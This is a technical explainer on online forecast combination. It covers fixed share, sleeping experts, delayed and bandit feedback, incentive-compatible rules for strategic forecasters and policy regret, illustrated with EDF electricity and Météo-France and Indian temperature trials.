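Suppose a pool with a learning rate of 1 has a regular forecaster and a cold one. For 600 days the regular forecaster loses 0.1 a day and the cold one loses 0.4. Then the weather changes and their losses swap.

| Rule | Weight on the cold forecaster before the change | Days until it holds half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| All past losses | below 10⁻⁷⁸ | 600 |
| Window of 60 days | 10⁻⁸ | 30 |
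| Window of 20 days | 0.002 | 10 |
| Discounting by 5% a day | 0.002 | 14 |
| Fixed share, α = 0.02 | 0.037 | 10 |

Exponential weights on the full record need as many days to forget the old pattern as they took to learn it. With a window, the weights move twice as fast after the change, because each day the window drops an old loss and adds a new one. Windows do well in this example because it contains no noise. On real data, every isolated large error moves the weights twice, once when it enters the window and again when it leaves.

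Fixed share keeps a weight of 0.037 on the cold forecaster, which adds about 6.7 to the expected loss of a random pick over the 600 ordinary days. If the change lasts only ten days, sharing reduces the loss by about 0.7, which is less than it added. If the change lasts 100 days, the reduction is about 26. Pfitzner and colleagues also consider fixed share better suited to abrupt changes that last. In their trial, it put more weight on the biased forecasters but added noise.

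### Forecasters that are silent on some days

A forecast may be missing because a model run crashed, or because the forecaster covers only winter or only working days. In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues call a forecaster *awake* in the rounds when it gives a forecast and *asleep* in the others. One of their examples is sorting news articles by subject with one forecaster for each word, which is awake only when its word appears in the article. The pool can have about 100,000 forecasters, with only a few awake for a short article.

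Their method changes two steps of exponential weights:

1. Blend only the forecasts of those awake, after rescaling their weights to add up to one.
2. After the outcome, update only the weights of those awake, and rescale them so that together they hold the same total as before. Leave the other weights as they are.

Suppose three forecasters have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third gives no forecast. The blend then weights the first two 0.625 and 0.375. If the first loses 0.4, the second loses nothing and η is 1, their new weights are 0.42 and 0.38, and the third's stays at 0.2.

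Regret needs a new definition, because possibly no forecaster is awake all the time. The regret against forecaster i becomes

the sum, over the rounds in which i was awake, of (selector's loss − loss of i).

This comparison counts the same days for the selector and the forecaster, so a forecaster gains nothing by staying silent when the weather is difficult. We can also treat a sleeping forecaster as repeating the selector's own forecast. The two losses are then equal, and the round adds nothing to the regret. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is still (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

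When the benchmark is a fixed mixture, each round's comparison uses only the forecasters awake, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. Sleep does weaken the guarantee in this case. Under logarithmic loss, if the forecasters awake hold a share U of the mixture's weight in every round, the extra loss is at most (ln N)/U, so the bound doubles if half the weight is always asleep.

### Electricity demand in Slovakia and France

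In *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2013) adapted fixed share to forecasters that are sometimes asleep, meaning they give no forecast. When a forecaster falls asleep, its whole weight is split equally among those awake. As far as they knew, they were the first to compete with sequences of forecasters in this setting. They tested the method on two data sets from the electricity company EDF.

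The Slovakian data contain hourly forecasts from 35 forecasters for 2005 to 2007. The reported results cover only demand between 11:00 and 12:00, which gives 1,095 rounds. Nothing is known about how the forecasters worked.

For France the team built 24 forecasters from data up to August 2007 and tested them on the following year in half-hour steps. Fifteen were variants of EDF's regression model, and twelve of these were inactive in summer because they would have duplicated the other three. Eight came from a more flexible statistical model and were inactive around public holidays, when their makers knew they did badly. The last one looked for similar days in the past. Without holidays and a few other special days, the test covered 320 days, or 15,360 rounds.

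The next table gives root mean squared errors for rules that always used the learning and sharing rates with the lowest total loss so far. This is following the leader among settings, and it comes with no guarantee, but the theoretically best learning rates were so low that they nearly reproduced the simple average.

| Method | Slovakia (MW) | France (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of those awake | 31.1 | 0.724 |
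| Best single forecaster in hindsight | 30.4 | 0.782 |
| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | 29.2 | 0.683 |
| Exponential weights | 30.7 | 0.724 |
| Exponential weights, gradient trick | 28.4 | 0.640 |
| Fixed share | 27.8 | 0.658 |
| Fixed share, gradient trick | 28.5 | 0.623 |
| Best sequence with at most 50 changes, in hindsight | 23.1 | 0.534 |

(The paper's text gives the French best fixed mixture as 0.696, against 0.683 in its table.)

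The best rule on each data set used fixed share. Its error was about 5% lower than that of the best fixed mixture in Slovakia and 9% lower in France, even though that mixture could be identified only in hindsight. Plain exponential weights did no better than the simple average in France. Sharing and the gradient trick each improved plain exponential weights, but in Slovakia the two together did slightly worse than sharing alone.

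Oddly, the best sequence with at most ten changes in the Slovakian data had an error of 32.1, worse than the best single forecaster's 30.4. Some good forecasters made no forecasts at difficult times, whereas a sequence must always use an active forecaster. Raw errors therefore make forecasters that are often inactive look better than they are. In France, the specialised forecasters were more active in difficult periods, so they looked worse than they were.

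A lower average error could hide occasional large errors, which in electricity forecasting can lead to financial penalties or blackouts. Devaine and colleagues therefore looked at the spread of the errors on the French data for each half-hour of the day. The combined forecasts had fewer large errors than both the best single forecaster and the best fixed mixture.

### Deciding whom to wake

EDF knew beforehand when its specialists should sleep, but nobody knows beforehand on which days the cold quantiles will be right in Chamonix. The second part of the French temperature study predicts it. For each station and lead time, Pfitzner and colleagues trained boosted regression trees, which add up many small decision trees, to forecast the error of the blend without the four biased quantiles. The inputs imitate what a human forecaster checks in the morning, such as how far the models disagree and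 how wrong they were in the first hours of the run. The rule is then simple:

- If the trees expect the blend to be at least 0.5 degrees too warm, the 10% and 30% quantiles wake up.
- If they expect it to be at least 0.5 degrees too cold, the 70% and 90% quantiles wake up.
- Otherwise all four sleep. The other seven forecasters are always awake.

Before every forecast, the trees were retrained on all earlier data for that station and lead time. Bernstein Online Aggregation, the best rule in the first part, set the weights.

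| Test | Without sleeping | With sleeping |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 stations and 18 lead times, root mean squared error | 1.24 °C | 1.21 °C |
| The same, error exceeded 5% of the time | 2.53 °C | 2.46 °C |
| Chamonix, 48 hours ahead, root mean squared error | 1.68 °C | 1.54 °C |
| The same, error exceeded 5% of the time | 3.53 °C | 3.06 °C |
| November and December, observed temperature between −1 and 1 °C, root mean squared error | 1.45 °C | 1.29 °C |

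During the ten days in Chamonix, the trees always activated the right pair, and the errors were closer to zero on nearly every day. The overall gain is small but was statistically significant for 36% of the combinations of station and lead time. It also made the rule more accurate than the best fixed mixture, at 1.23 °C, which none of the rules in the first part had beaten. The gain near freezing matters more in practice, because a difference of one degree there can determine whether rain or snow falls.

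The trees did not classify very well, scoring 0.23 on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1. At Montpellier, Orange, Perpignan and Tarbes, the method tended not to reduce the large errors. Perfect trees would have lowered the overall error to 1.08 °C, while quantiles that were exactly right whenever the existing trees activated them would have lowered it to 0.89 °C, so improving the specialists could reduce the error more than improving the trees. The team chose the threshold and tree settings using data from September 2023 to February 2025, after the test period, which slightly favours the method because a selector working in 2020 could not have used those data. However, many settings gave almost the same result, so this probably made little difference.

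### Outcomes that arrive late

So far, each score has arrived before the next forecast. If a selector issues a forecast every day for the weather 14 days ahead, today's choice can use only the scores of forecasts issued at least 14 days ago. Let D be this delay in rounds, with D = 1 for the ordinary case.

One solution is to run D separate copies of the rule and use them in turn. With a delay of 14, the first copy handles days 1, 15, 29 and so on, and by the time its turn comes round again it has its last score. Each copy plays an ordinary series of T/D rounds, so the regrets add up to at most

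D × √((T/(2D)) ln N) = √D × √((T/2) ln N).

In general, no rule can avoid the factor √D. Suppose each forecaster's loss stays the same within each block of D rounds. The selector learns nothing about a block until it is over, so each block acts as a single round with losses up to D.

The other solution is to keep one record and use whatever scores have arrived. With exponential weights, each missing loss can change the expected loss of a round by at most η/4, and D − 1 losses are missing. Adding this to the usual bound and choosing the best η multiplies that bound by √(2D − 1).

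| Delay D | Separate copies | One record | Separate copies, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 90 | 122 | 8.1 |
| 14 | 127 | 176 | 16.1 |
| 28 | 180 | 252 | 32.2 |

The table is again for ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, and the last column uses the aggregating algorithm. The separate copies have the better guarantee, but each learns from only one day in every D. When conditions are fairly steady, a single record with a reduced learning rate uses the data better.

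For France, EDF needed forecasts at noon for all 48 half-hours of the next day. Devaine and colleagues therefore updated the weights from new losses once a day, and in between adjusted them only when forecasters fell asleep or woke up. Each day then acts as one round with losses up to 48, and the regret bound is √48 (about seven) times as large as with immediate scores. The results show the effect of stale weights. The fixed share rule clearly beat the best fixed mixture between 12:00 and 21:00, soon after the update, but was slightly worse between 6:00 and 12:00. The team expected that an extra update around midnight would help.

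Delayed scores also make it harder to adapt when the best forecaster changes. With forecasts 14 days ahead, the scores from a ten-day cold spell arrive when the selector is already choosing forecasts for days after the spell has ended. Faster forgetting would then put more weight on the forecasters that did well in the cold, just when they are wrong again. Only information known in advance, such as the season or the spread of today's forecasts, can help with changes shorter than the delay.

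### Telling a real change from noise

A rule that can react quickly to real changes also reacts to chance, so some jumps in the plotted weights are meaningless. In the French trial with a 500-day window, weight moved rapidly between the two best forecasters, the corrected versions of the European and the French high-resolution models. Their forecasts were so similar that the blend hardly changed. When two forecasters are this similar, the selector should plot the sum of their weights, which stays steady if weight is only moving between them.

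Agreement between different rules is better evidence of a change in quality. Just before round 1,200, all the no-regret rules in the trial quickly moved weight to the uncorrected French model, and Pfitzner and colleagues took such joint moves as a sign that the model's quality had changed. The rules use the same losses, so their agreement is not independent evidence, but it does rule out a quirk of one formula or learning rate.

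A rough test is to take the daily difference in loss between the new favourite and the old one, and compare its average over the last k days with its standard deviation divided by √k. If the average gap is 0.05 and the daily standard deviation is 0.2, the gap reaches two standard errors after 64 days. Two standard errors is too low a threshold for a selector who checks every day and always tests the current favourite, because the luckiest of ten equally good forecasters lies about 1.5 standard errors ahead of the average by chance. Errors on neighbouring days also tend to be similar, so 64 days contain less information than the formula assumes.

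The most direct way to check whether sharing helps is to run the rule with sharing and again with α = 0, then compare the total losses. If sharing has not reduced the total loss over a year or more, the changes in that pool were probably too small or too brief to follow. A known cause of change, such as a new version of one of the models, justifies reacting sooner than the statistics alone would.

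## When scores are incomplete or forecasters compete to be chosen

A late score can still be used to correct the weights, but some scores never arrive. A town that pays for one consultant's forecast each day never learns what the others would have said. This is the partial information model, also called *bandit feedback* in machine learning papers, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

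### Learning from the chosen forecaster alone

With bandit feedback, the selector has to keep trying forecasters that look bad. Suppose F loses 0.4 every day, while G loses 1 on the first day and 0.1 on every later day. The selector tries G on day 1 and F on day 2, and then follows whichever has the lower average among the losses it has seen. F has the lower average, so the selector never gets another score for G. Over 1,000 days it loses 400.6, compared with 100.9 for G.

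Exp3, a rule that Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, avoids this by running exponential weights on estimated losses. If the selector follows forecaster i with probability pᵢ, the estimate for that round is

ℓᵢ/pᵢ if the selector followed i, and 0 otherwise.

On average this estimate equals pᵢ × ℓᵢ/pᵢ = ℓᵢ, the true loss. In the example, F's estimated total grows by an average of 0.4 a day and G's by 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.026, G has about 90% of the weight after roughly 290 days.

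Loss estimates can get very large. If the selector follows a forecaster 1% of the time and that forecaster's loss is 1, the estimate is 100, and the forecaster's weight may take a long time to recover. Some versions therefore pick a forecaster uniformly at random in a small share γ of the rounds, which keeps every estimate below N/γ.

The missing scores also raise the regret. For nonnegative losses of any size, the noise term in the exponential weights proof is at most η/2 times the weighted average of the squared losses. The squared loss estimate for forecaster i has mean ℓᵢ²/pᵢ, and weighting it by pᵢ leaves ℓᵢ², so the sum over all forecasters is at most N. The regret bound is therefore (ln N)/η + ηNT/2, which equals √(2TN ln N) at the best η. This is 2√N times the bound when all scores are seen.

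| Forecasters | Bound with all scores, 1,000 rounds | Bound with only the chosen one's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.6 | 52.7 |
| 10 | 33.9 | 215 |
| 100 | 48.0 | 960 |

With 100 forecasters the guarantee is almost useless, because the selector sees each forecaster's score only about ten times. A better rule can remove the logarithm from the bound, but no rule can guarantee regret below order √(TN).

*Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer, 2013) gives a rule that asks M of the N forecasters in each round and has regret of order √((N/M) T ln N) over T rounds. Asking three forecasters instead of one divides this bound by about 1.7.

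### Paying for outcomes

Sometimes finding out the outcome costs money. For example, a bank sees the verdicts of all its fraud detectors but has to pay an investigator to find out whether a payment was fraudulent. The selector can check each round with probability ε, divide every forecaster's loss by ε when it does, and count the losses as 0 when it doesn't. By the same calculation as before, the regret is at most T√(2 ln N / k), where k = εT is the expected number of checks. For a given number of forecasters, the bound on regret per round depends only on k, not on the length of the series. With ten forecasters, it is about 0.21 for 100 expected checks and 0.068 for 1,000, whether there are 10,000 payments or a million.

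No rule can improve on this rate in general. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) gives a lower bound of 0.36 T√(α ln(N − 1)/k), where α reflects how much the losses vary. If each check reveals only one forecaster's loss, ln(N − 1) becomes N and the constant falls to 0.04.

The regret bound can be lower if a check also reveals, before the selector chooses, which option will be best in that round. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) gives a bound for this case equal to the smaller of 2T√(2 ln N / k) and 2T² ln N / k², provided that k is at least roughly √(T ln T / 2). With ten forecasters, 10,000 rounds and 1,000 checks, the two terms are 1,357 and 461, so the bound is 461.

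The selector can also choose which outcomes to buy. If all the forecasters with much weight agree, the selector learns little from the outcome about which of them is better, so it should buy more often when they disagree. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) tests a rule that adjusts the probability of buying an outcome from round to round. In simulations with 225 forecasters and 50,000 rounds, its regret was only slightly higher than if it had bought every outcome, and it bought far fewer.

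### Why the best score rewards exaggeration

So far the forecasters have had no stake in the selection. If being followed brings money or fame, they may stop reporting what they believe. Proper losses don't prevent this, because they make honesty the best strategy only for a forecaster who wants a low expected loss, and a forecaster who wants to win cares about having a lower loss than the others.

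*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters compete for the best score on one event, whose probability they believe is 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster believes has a 20% chance. By reporting 0.95 instead, the first forecaster wins if the event happens, which has an 80% chance by the same belief. This exaggeration raises the forecaster's expected squared loss from 0.160 to 0.183, but the prize depends only on whose score is better.

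Andrew Landgraf did something similar to win a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. He modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Having many events does not always make such tactics pointless, though many organisers hope it does. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) finds cases where forecasters who respond to each other's incentives stay dishonest however many events there are.

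Picking the forecaster with the best score can encourage exaggeration, and it can also shut out the most accurate forecaster. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is exactly right but can't win, because Bob has the best score if the event happens and Charlie has the best score if it doesn't.

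### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest makes honest reporting strictly better than every other report. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but there are only finitely many ways to assign a winner to each outcome, so some different reports must lead to the same winner for every outcome.

Their solution is a lottery in which forecaster i wins with probability

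(1/N) × (1 − ℓᵢ + average loss of the others).

These probabilities add up to one. A forecaster's own report affects only ℓᵢ, so the chance of winning is highest when the expected loss is lowest, and under a strictly proper loss that happens when the report is honest. In the example above, the first forecaster expects to win with probability 0.505 by reporting 0.8 and 0.494 by reporting 0.95. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores would not keep reports honest, because the sum depends on the outcome. The 2018 version of the same paper shows that if two forecasters both believe 0.9, one of them could raise the chance of winning under that rule from 0.5 to 0.509 by reporting 0.8.

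For several events, the organiser runs one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. Honest reporting remains the best strategy only if the forecasters believe the events are independent. Suppose instead that either all the events happen, with probability 0.8, or none do, and that the rival honestly reports 0.8. If the events happen, a forecaster who always reports 1 wins each lottery with probability 0.52, which almost guarantees the prize over a long series. That forecaster's overall chance of winning is therefore close to 0.8, compared with 0.5 for reporting honestly.

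The drawback is that the choice depends heavily on luck. Even a perfect forecaster among very poor ones wins a single lottery with probability at most 2/N. For a pool of 100 forecasters, the table gives the number of events that is enough to choose, with 95% confidence, one whose average squared error against the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best.

| Method | Events |
|---|---|
| Best total score, if everybody is honest | 1,520 |
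| Lotteries, 2018 bound | 17.6 million |
| Lotteries, Frongillo and colleagues' bound | 444,000 |
| Random pick by exponential weights, η = 0.0025 | 166,000 |

For comparison, the Kaggle contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 events. These bounds are conservative, but the difference in their growth rates is real. With 1,000 forecasters, the bound for the lotteries rises to 5.6 million, while the bound for exponential weights rises only to 212,000.

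Another approach is to change the score. *WOMAC* (2025) shows that if an organiser knew the true probabilities and scored forecasts against them, honesty would be an equilibrium under a wide range of beliefs. In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so the paper proposes a contest that estimates them from the forecasters' own predictions.

### Learning rules that keep forecasters honest

The same problem arises in every round of a no-regret rule, and the rule's guarantee covers only the reports it receives. If forecasters distort their reports, the rule may match the best of the distorted forecasts and still do far worse than it would have by following the best forecaster's real beliefs.

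Rules that multiply weights and rescale them give forecasters a slight incentive to misreport. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, show this for a rule that multiplies each weight by 1 − ηℓ. Take three forecasters with equal weights and η = 0.5. One believes the chance of rain is 50%, and the others say 0%. If it rains, the other two lose half their weight, so a small gain in the first forecaster's weight raises its share of the total by more than it would on a dry day. The first forecaster's best report is therefore about 53%, which raises its expected probability of selection only from 0.3855 to 0.3857.

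Their own rule, Weighted-Score Update (WSU), multiplies each weight by 1 + ηr, where r is again the forecaster's advantage over the pool. The weighted advantages add up to zero, so the weights still add up to one without rescaling. Each forecaster's next weight is a linear function of its own loss, so a forecaster who cares only about the next round does best by reporting honestly. The regret is at most 2√(T ln N), about 2.8 times the usual bound. WSU does not achieve the constant regret that blending does under squared loss, and Freeman and colleagues leave open whether any truthful rule can.

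Their rule for bandit feedback, WSU-UX, puts importance-weighted estimates into the same update and mixes in some uniform exploration, because otherwise a large estimate could push a weight below zero. Its regret is of order T^(2/3). Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, show that no choice of the learning rate η and the amount of exploration γ improves this rate in the worst case, but that slightly reducing each loss before estimating it improves the rate to √(TN ln N), the same as Exp3's. Another of their rules, LB-Prod, needs no estimates. It takes a fraction η × loss of the followed forecaster's probability and shares it among all forecasters in proportion to the squares of their probabilities.

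Frongillo and colleagues instead keep exponential weights and show that forecasters have limited reason to misreport. If the learning rate η is below ¼, any report more than 4η from a forecaster's belief is worse for them than some other report, whatever the others do. With ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, η is 0.015, so reports stay within about six percentage points of beliefs. Even with these distortions, regret against the forecasters' true beliefs is at most 2√(10 T ln N), including when they plan many rounds ahead. Forecasters may still waste effort on strategic reporting, and a lower η reduces the incentive to misreport but slows learning.

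The table gives the bounds for ten forecasters.

| Rule | Scores seen | Honesty | 1,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | all | assumed | 33.9 | 1,073 |
| WSU | all | exact, for the next round | 96 | 3,035 |
| Exponential weights, Frongillo and colleagues' rate | all | approximate, for any later rounds | 303 | 9,597 |
| Exp3 | chosen only | assumed | 215 | 6,786 |
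| LB-Prod | chosen only | exact, for the next round | 830 | 33,400 |
| WSU-UX | chosen only | exact, for the next round | none | 143,400 |

Exact honesty from forecasters who look further ahead was an open problem until Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, solved it. Their rule turns the event lotteries upside down:

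1. For every past round, draw one forecaster at random.
2. Give that forecaster a penalty point with probability ½ + ℓ/4, where ℓ is its loss in that round.
3. Follow the forecaster with the fewest points, breaking ties at random.
4. Before the next choice, draw all the points again.

This rule is a version of following the perturbed leader, and its regret is of order √(TN) ln T. Only one forecaster's loss counts in each past round, much as with bandit feedback, which is why N appears without a logarithm. Letting every forecaster draw a point in every round would lower the regret, but the rule would no longer be truthful. Komiyama and colleagues conjecture that no exactly truthful rule can have regret of lower order than √(TN). When only the chosen forecaster's scores are observed, their bound on the regret is of order T^(2/3) N^(1/3) ln T.

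Their result requires forecasters to believe that a rival's loss in one round is independent of its losses in later rounds. Otherwise a forecaster might reason that it can win only if the rival turns out to forecast poorly, and choose its first report to do well in that case.

It is less clear how much these differences matter in practice. Freeman and colleagues ran their rules on forecasts of American football games from a public contest, with 267 games a season. WSU did almost exactly as well as ordinary multiplicative weights, and WSU-UX did only slightly worse than Exp3. An earlier lottery rule for forward-looking forecasters did worse than WSU, especially with large pools. Because the test used recorded forecasts, it measures how much performance the truthful rules lose, but not how much they gain by encouraging honest forecasts. Freeman and colleagues recommend WSU even when forecasters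 plan ahead, since the gains from misreporting under it were very small in their examples.

### When the choice changes what happens next

Regret is misleading when following a forecaster changes how well that forecaster performs, just as it is when a large fund's trades move prices. Suppose H uses the fee from being followed to buy better data, and so loses 0.2 on the day after being followed and 0.6 on any other day, while J always loses 0.4. A selector who follows J for 1,000 days loses 400 and has zero regret, because H loses 600 on those same days. A selector who always followed H would have lost 200.4.

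Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced *policy regret* for such cases. Let ℓₜ(i₁, …, iₜ) be the loss in round t after the picks i₁ to iₜ. Ordinary regret is

sum of ℓₜ(i₁, …, iₜ) − min over i of the sum of ℓₜ(i₁, …, iₜ₋₁, i),

which changes only the current pick and keeps the real history. Policy regret is

sum of ℓₜ(i₁, …, iₜ) − min over i of the sum of ℓₜ(i, i, …, i),

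which replaces the whole history. In the example it is 199.6. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the environment adapts to the selector.

A no-regret rule can settle on the wrong forecaster here. Once the probability of following H falls below one half, H's expected loss is above J's 0.4, so the rule lowers that probability further. Scoring every forecast doesn't help, because H's score on a day after the selector followed J measures only how H does without the fee.

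If the effects of a pick last at most m rounds, the selector can hold each pick for a block of B rounds, ignore the first m scores and treat the rest as one round of a bandit rule. With Exp3, the policy regret is at most

√(2TBN ln N) + mT/B.

For two forecasters, a million rounds and m = 1, the best block length is about 113 and the bound is about 26,500. Without such effects, the bound would be 1,665.

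Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit rule can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T if the effects of a choice can last forever. Suppose the first contract decides which of two forecasting firms survives, and one firm would lose 1 every day while the other would lose nothing. Whatever probabilities the selector uses on the first day, one of the firms has at least a 50% chance of getting the contract. If that firm is the one that would lose 1 every day, the expected policy regret is at least T/2, and the selector can't reduce it later because the other firm is gone.

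## Testing the rules against the simple average

The simple average is one of the fixed mixtures, so a rule that competes with the best fixed mixture can't do much worse than the simple average in the long run. But with ten forecasters, the regret bound from the gradient trick is still 67.9 after 1,000 rounds, and many records are much shorter than that. Only a trial on the user's own forecasts can show whether a rule is worth adopting.

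### Setting up the trial

The trial needs four benchmarks:

- The simple average uses no past scores. If a rule can't beat it, the scores were no help in setting the weights.
- The best forecaster in hindsight is the target of the basic guarantee.
- The best fixed mixture in hindsight is the harder target, which the gradient trick aims at.
- The method in use is what the user would give up.

Each forecast in the trial, and each setting of the rule, may depend only on scores that the selector would have had at the time, allowing for any delay in receiving them. If the selector tries twenty learning rates and reports the one with the lowest loss over the whole trial, the result relies on hindsight, just as the best fixed mixture does. The selector can instead tune the rate on an earlier part of the record or use a rule that sets its own rate.

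To rule out luck, the usual choice is a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. Let d be the benchmark's loss minus the rule's loss in each round. The test statistic is

average of d / √((c₀ + 2c₁ + 2c₂ + …)/T),

where c₀ is the variance of d and cₖ is the covariance between differences k rounds apart. Without the covariances, it is the ordinary average divided by its standard error. Suppose a rule gains 0.45 squared degrees a day on average and d has a standard deviation of 3. If the days are independent, the gain reaches two standard errors after 178 days. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.3, which fades geometrically with distance, it takes 330.

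A weather office runs this test at many places at once, so some differences will look significant by chance. With 594 tests at the 5% level, about 30 would look significant even if the two methods were equally good. To correct for this, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × (its rank)/594, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of the results counted as significant are false.

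### Temperatures in France

Pfitzner and colleagues ran the most complete of these trials, covering 33 weather stations from 30 March 2020 to 3 September 2023 (about 1,250 days) and 18 lead times from 6 to 84 hours. Each of the 594 combinations of station and lead time had its own weights. The pool had eleven forecasters: the raw output of two French models and the European one, a version of each corrected by a random forest, and five quantiles of a corrected ensemble. Beyond 48 hours, one of the French models drops out, leaving nine forecasters.

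The benchmark was the US National Blend of Models, which weights its bias-corrected models in inverse proportion to their recent loss. The team replaced its usual absolute loss with squared loss so that it was optimized for the same score as the other methods.

| Method | Root mean squared error (°C) | Error exceeded 5% of the time (°C) | Combinations where Bernstein Online Aggregation was significantly better |
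|---|---|---|---|
| European model, corrected | 1.42 | 2.9 | – |
| Simple average | 1.41 | 2.90 | 99.7% |
| Best forecaster in hindsight | 1.37 | 2.8 | 100% |
| National Blend of Models | 1.31 | 2.64 | 93.3% |
| Bernstein Online Aggregation, no gradient trick | 1.26 | 2.57 | – |
| Bernstein Online Aggregation, gradient trick | 1.24 | 2.53 | – |
| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | 1.23 | 2.5 | 0% |

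(The last column is for the version with the gradient trick and refers to root mean squared error.)

The rule's loss was 1.54 squared degrees, 23% lower than the simple average's 1.99. Its regret was about −0.34 a day against the best single forecaster and only about 0.025 a day against the best fixed mixture. The worst-case bound for exponential weights with errors of up to 10 degrees was 3.4 a day, which was far too pessimistic for this pool.

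The best fixed mixture was still significantly better than the rule at 78.1% of the combinations. The gap of 0.01 degrees is too small to matter to forecast users, but it is consistent across France and roughly reflects the accuracy lost by having to learn the weights.

The choice of target mattered more than the choice of formula. Without the gradient trick, exponential weights had an error of 1.27, ML-Prod 1.31 and ML-Poly 1.38, which is worse than the best forecaster. With it, all the rules had errors of 1.24 or 1.25. Bernstein Online Aggregation was then significantly better than exponential weights or ML-Prod at only one of the 594 combinations (0.2%).

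The simple average did better against the best forecaster than the table suggests. Its overall error was higher, but it was significantly more accurate at 47.5% of the combinations and significantly less accurate at 13.5%. A few places with large errors must therefore dominate the total. These are probably the Alpine stations, where raw models often have the wrong altitude. The simple average gives those models the same weight as the corrected ones. An office that looks only at the pooled error would miss this, so it should also count the places where each method is more accurate.

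The evidence on large errors is weaker. The rules' 95th percentile of absolute error was lower than that of the National Blend of Models, but not significantly so at any combination. It was significantly lower than the simple average's at about a fifth of the combinations.

In the trial, every method beat both the simple average and the best forecaster in hindsight, even with the 60-day window that Météo-France uses operationally. The no-regret rules gained much less from extending the window beyond about 600 days. Bernstein Online Aggregation had the lowest error at every length, and it and ML-Prod learned fastest with fewer than 250 past forecasts. The trial suggests that a longer window would help the office on average, though a short one adapts sooner when somebody changes a model. Computing time is no obstacle, since weights for about 2,500 stations and 32 lead times take roughly a minute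 on the office's supercomputer.

### Temperatures in India

Dhanuka and colleagues tested AdaWeather on probabilistic temperature forecasts up to three days ahead, for a grid over India in 2024 and 2025. The pool had five ensemble models: NVIDIA's FCN3, Google's FGN and GenCast, the Canadian GEM and the European ensemble. They scored forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score against a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model.

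| Method | Average score (°C) |
|---|---|
| Online rule for mixtures (VT-MOS) with a trained neural network in the pool | 0.503 |
| VT-MOS alone | 0.515 |
| Aggregating algorithm for the best single forecaster | 0.537 |
| Trained neural network alone | 0.541 |
| FCN3, the best single model | 0.583 |
| GEM | 0.615 |
| Simple average | 0.699 |
| FGN | 1.015 |
| GenCast | 1.026 |
| European ensemble | 1.193 |

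The simple average did worse than two of its five members, because the other three had scores nearly twice as high as the best member's. Any rule that can lower the weight of a poor forecaster will look good on such a pool. A simple average of only FCN3 and GEM, or of bias-corrected forecasts, would have been a harder benchmark.

The comparison with the trained network is more informative. Dhanuka and colleagues trained it on forecasts from 2019 to 2022 and used 2023 for validation, yet VT-MOS scored better despite starting the test with no earlier data. Adding the network to the pool as a sixth forecaster gave the best score of all, 0.503. A second trained combiner, a mixture-of-experts network, scored 0.557 alone, and adding it to the pool left the VT-MOS score unchanged at 0.515.

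As in France, the rule that competed with mixtures did better than the one that competed with single forecasters, by 0.515 to 0.537.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists, by contrast, have long found in many studies that the simple average beats weights that should be better in theory. They call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. An example with two forecasters shows where it comes from.

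Suppose the forecasters are unbiased, with mean squared errors a and b, and their errors have correlation ρ. Let D = a + b − 2ρ√(ab), which is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts. A blend that puts weight λ on the second forecaster has a mean squared error of

m + (λ − λ\*)²D,

where λ\* is the best weight and m = ab(1 − ρ²)/D is the lowest error that any weight can reach. Equal weights miss λ\* by (b − a)/(2D), so they cost (b − a)²/(4D) more than the minimum.

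A selector who estimates λ\* from T past rounds misses it too. If the errors are normally distributed and independent from round to round, the extra error averages m/(T − 2). This doesn't depend on D, because when the two forecasts are closer together, the weight is harder to estimate but a wrong weight adds less error, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Equal weights therefore do better on average as long as

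T < 2 + 4ab(1 − ρ²)/(b − a)².

When a = 1, b = 1.2 and ρ = 0.5, the best weight on the second forecaster is 0.41, which gives an error of 0.815. Equal weights give 0.824, so perfect weights would reduce the error by only about 1%. Weights estimated from 20 past rounds give an average error of 0.860. Estimated weights do better than equal weights on average only after 92 rounds, or 23 years of quarterly forecasts.

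| Second forecaster's extra mean squared error | Rounds needed, correlation 0.5 | Rounds needed, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7,652 | 1,940 |
| 10% | 332 | 86 |
| 20% | 92 | 25 |
| 50% | 20 | 7 |

(In the bottom right cell the best weight on the second forecaster is −0.35, which many users would rule out.)

In the worked example, combining the forecasts greatly reduces the error, which is 1 for the better forecaster alone. Fine-tuning the weights reduces it only slightly more, and noise in the estimate easily cancels that gain.

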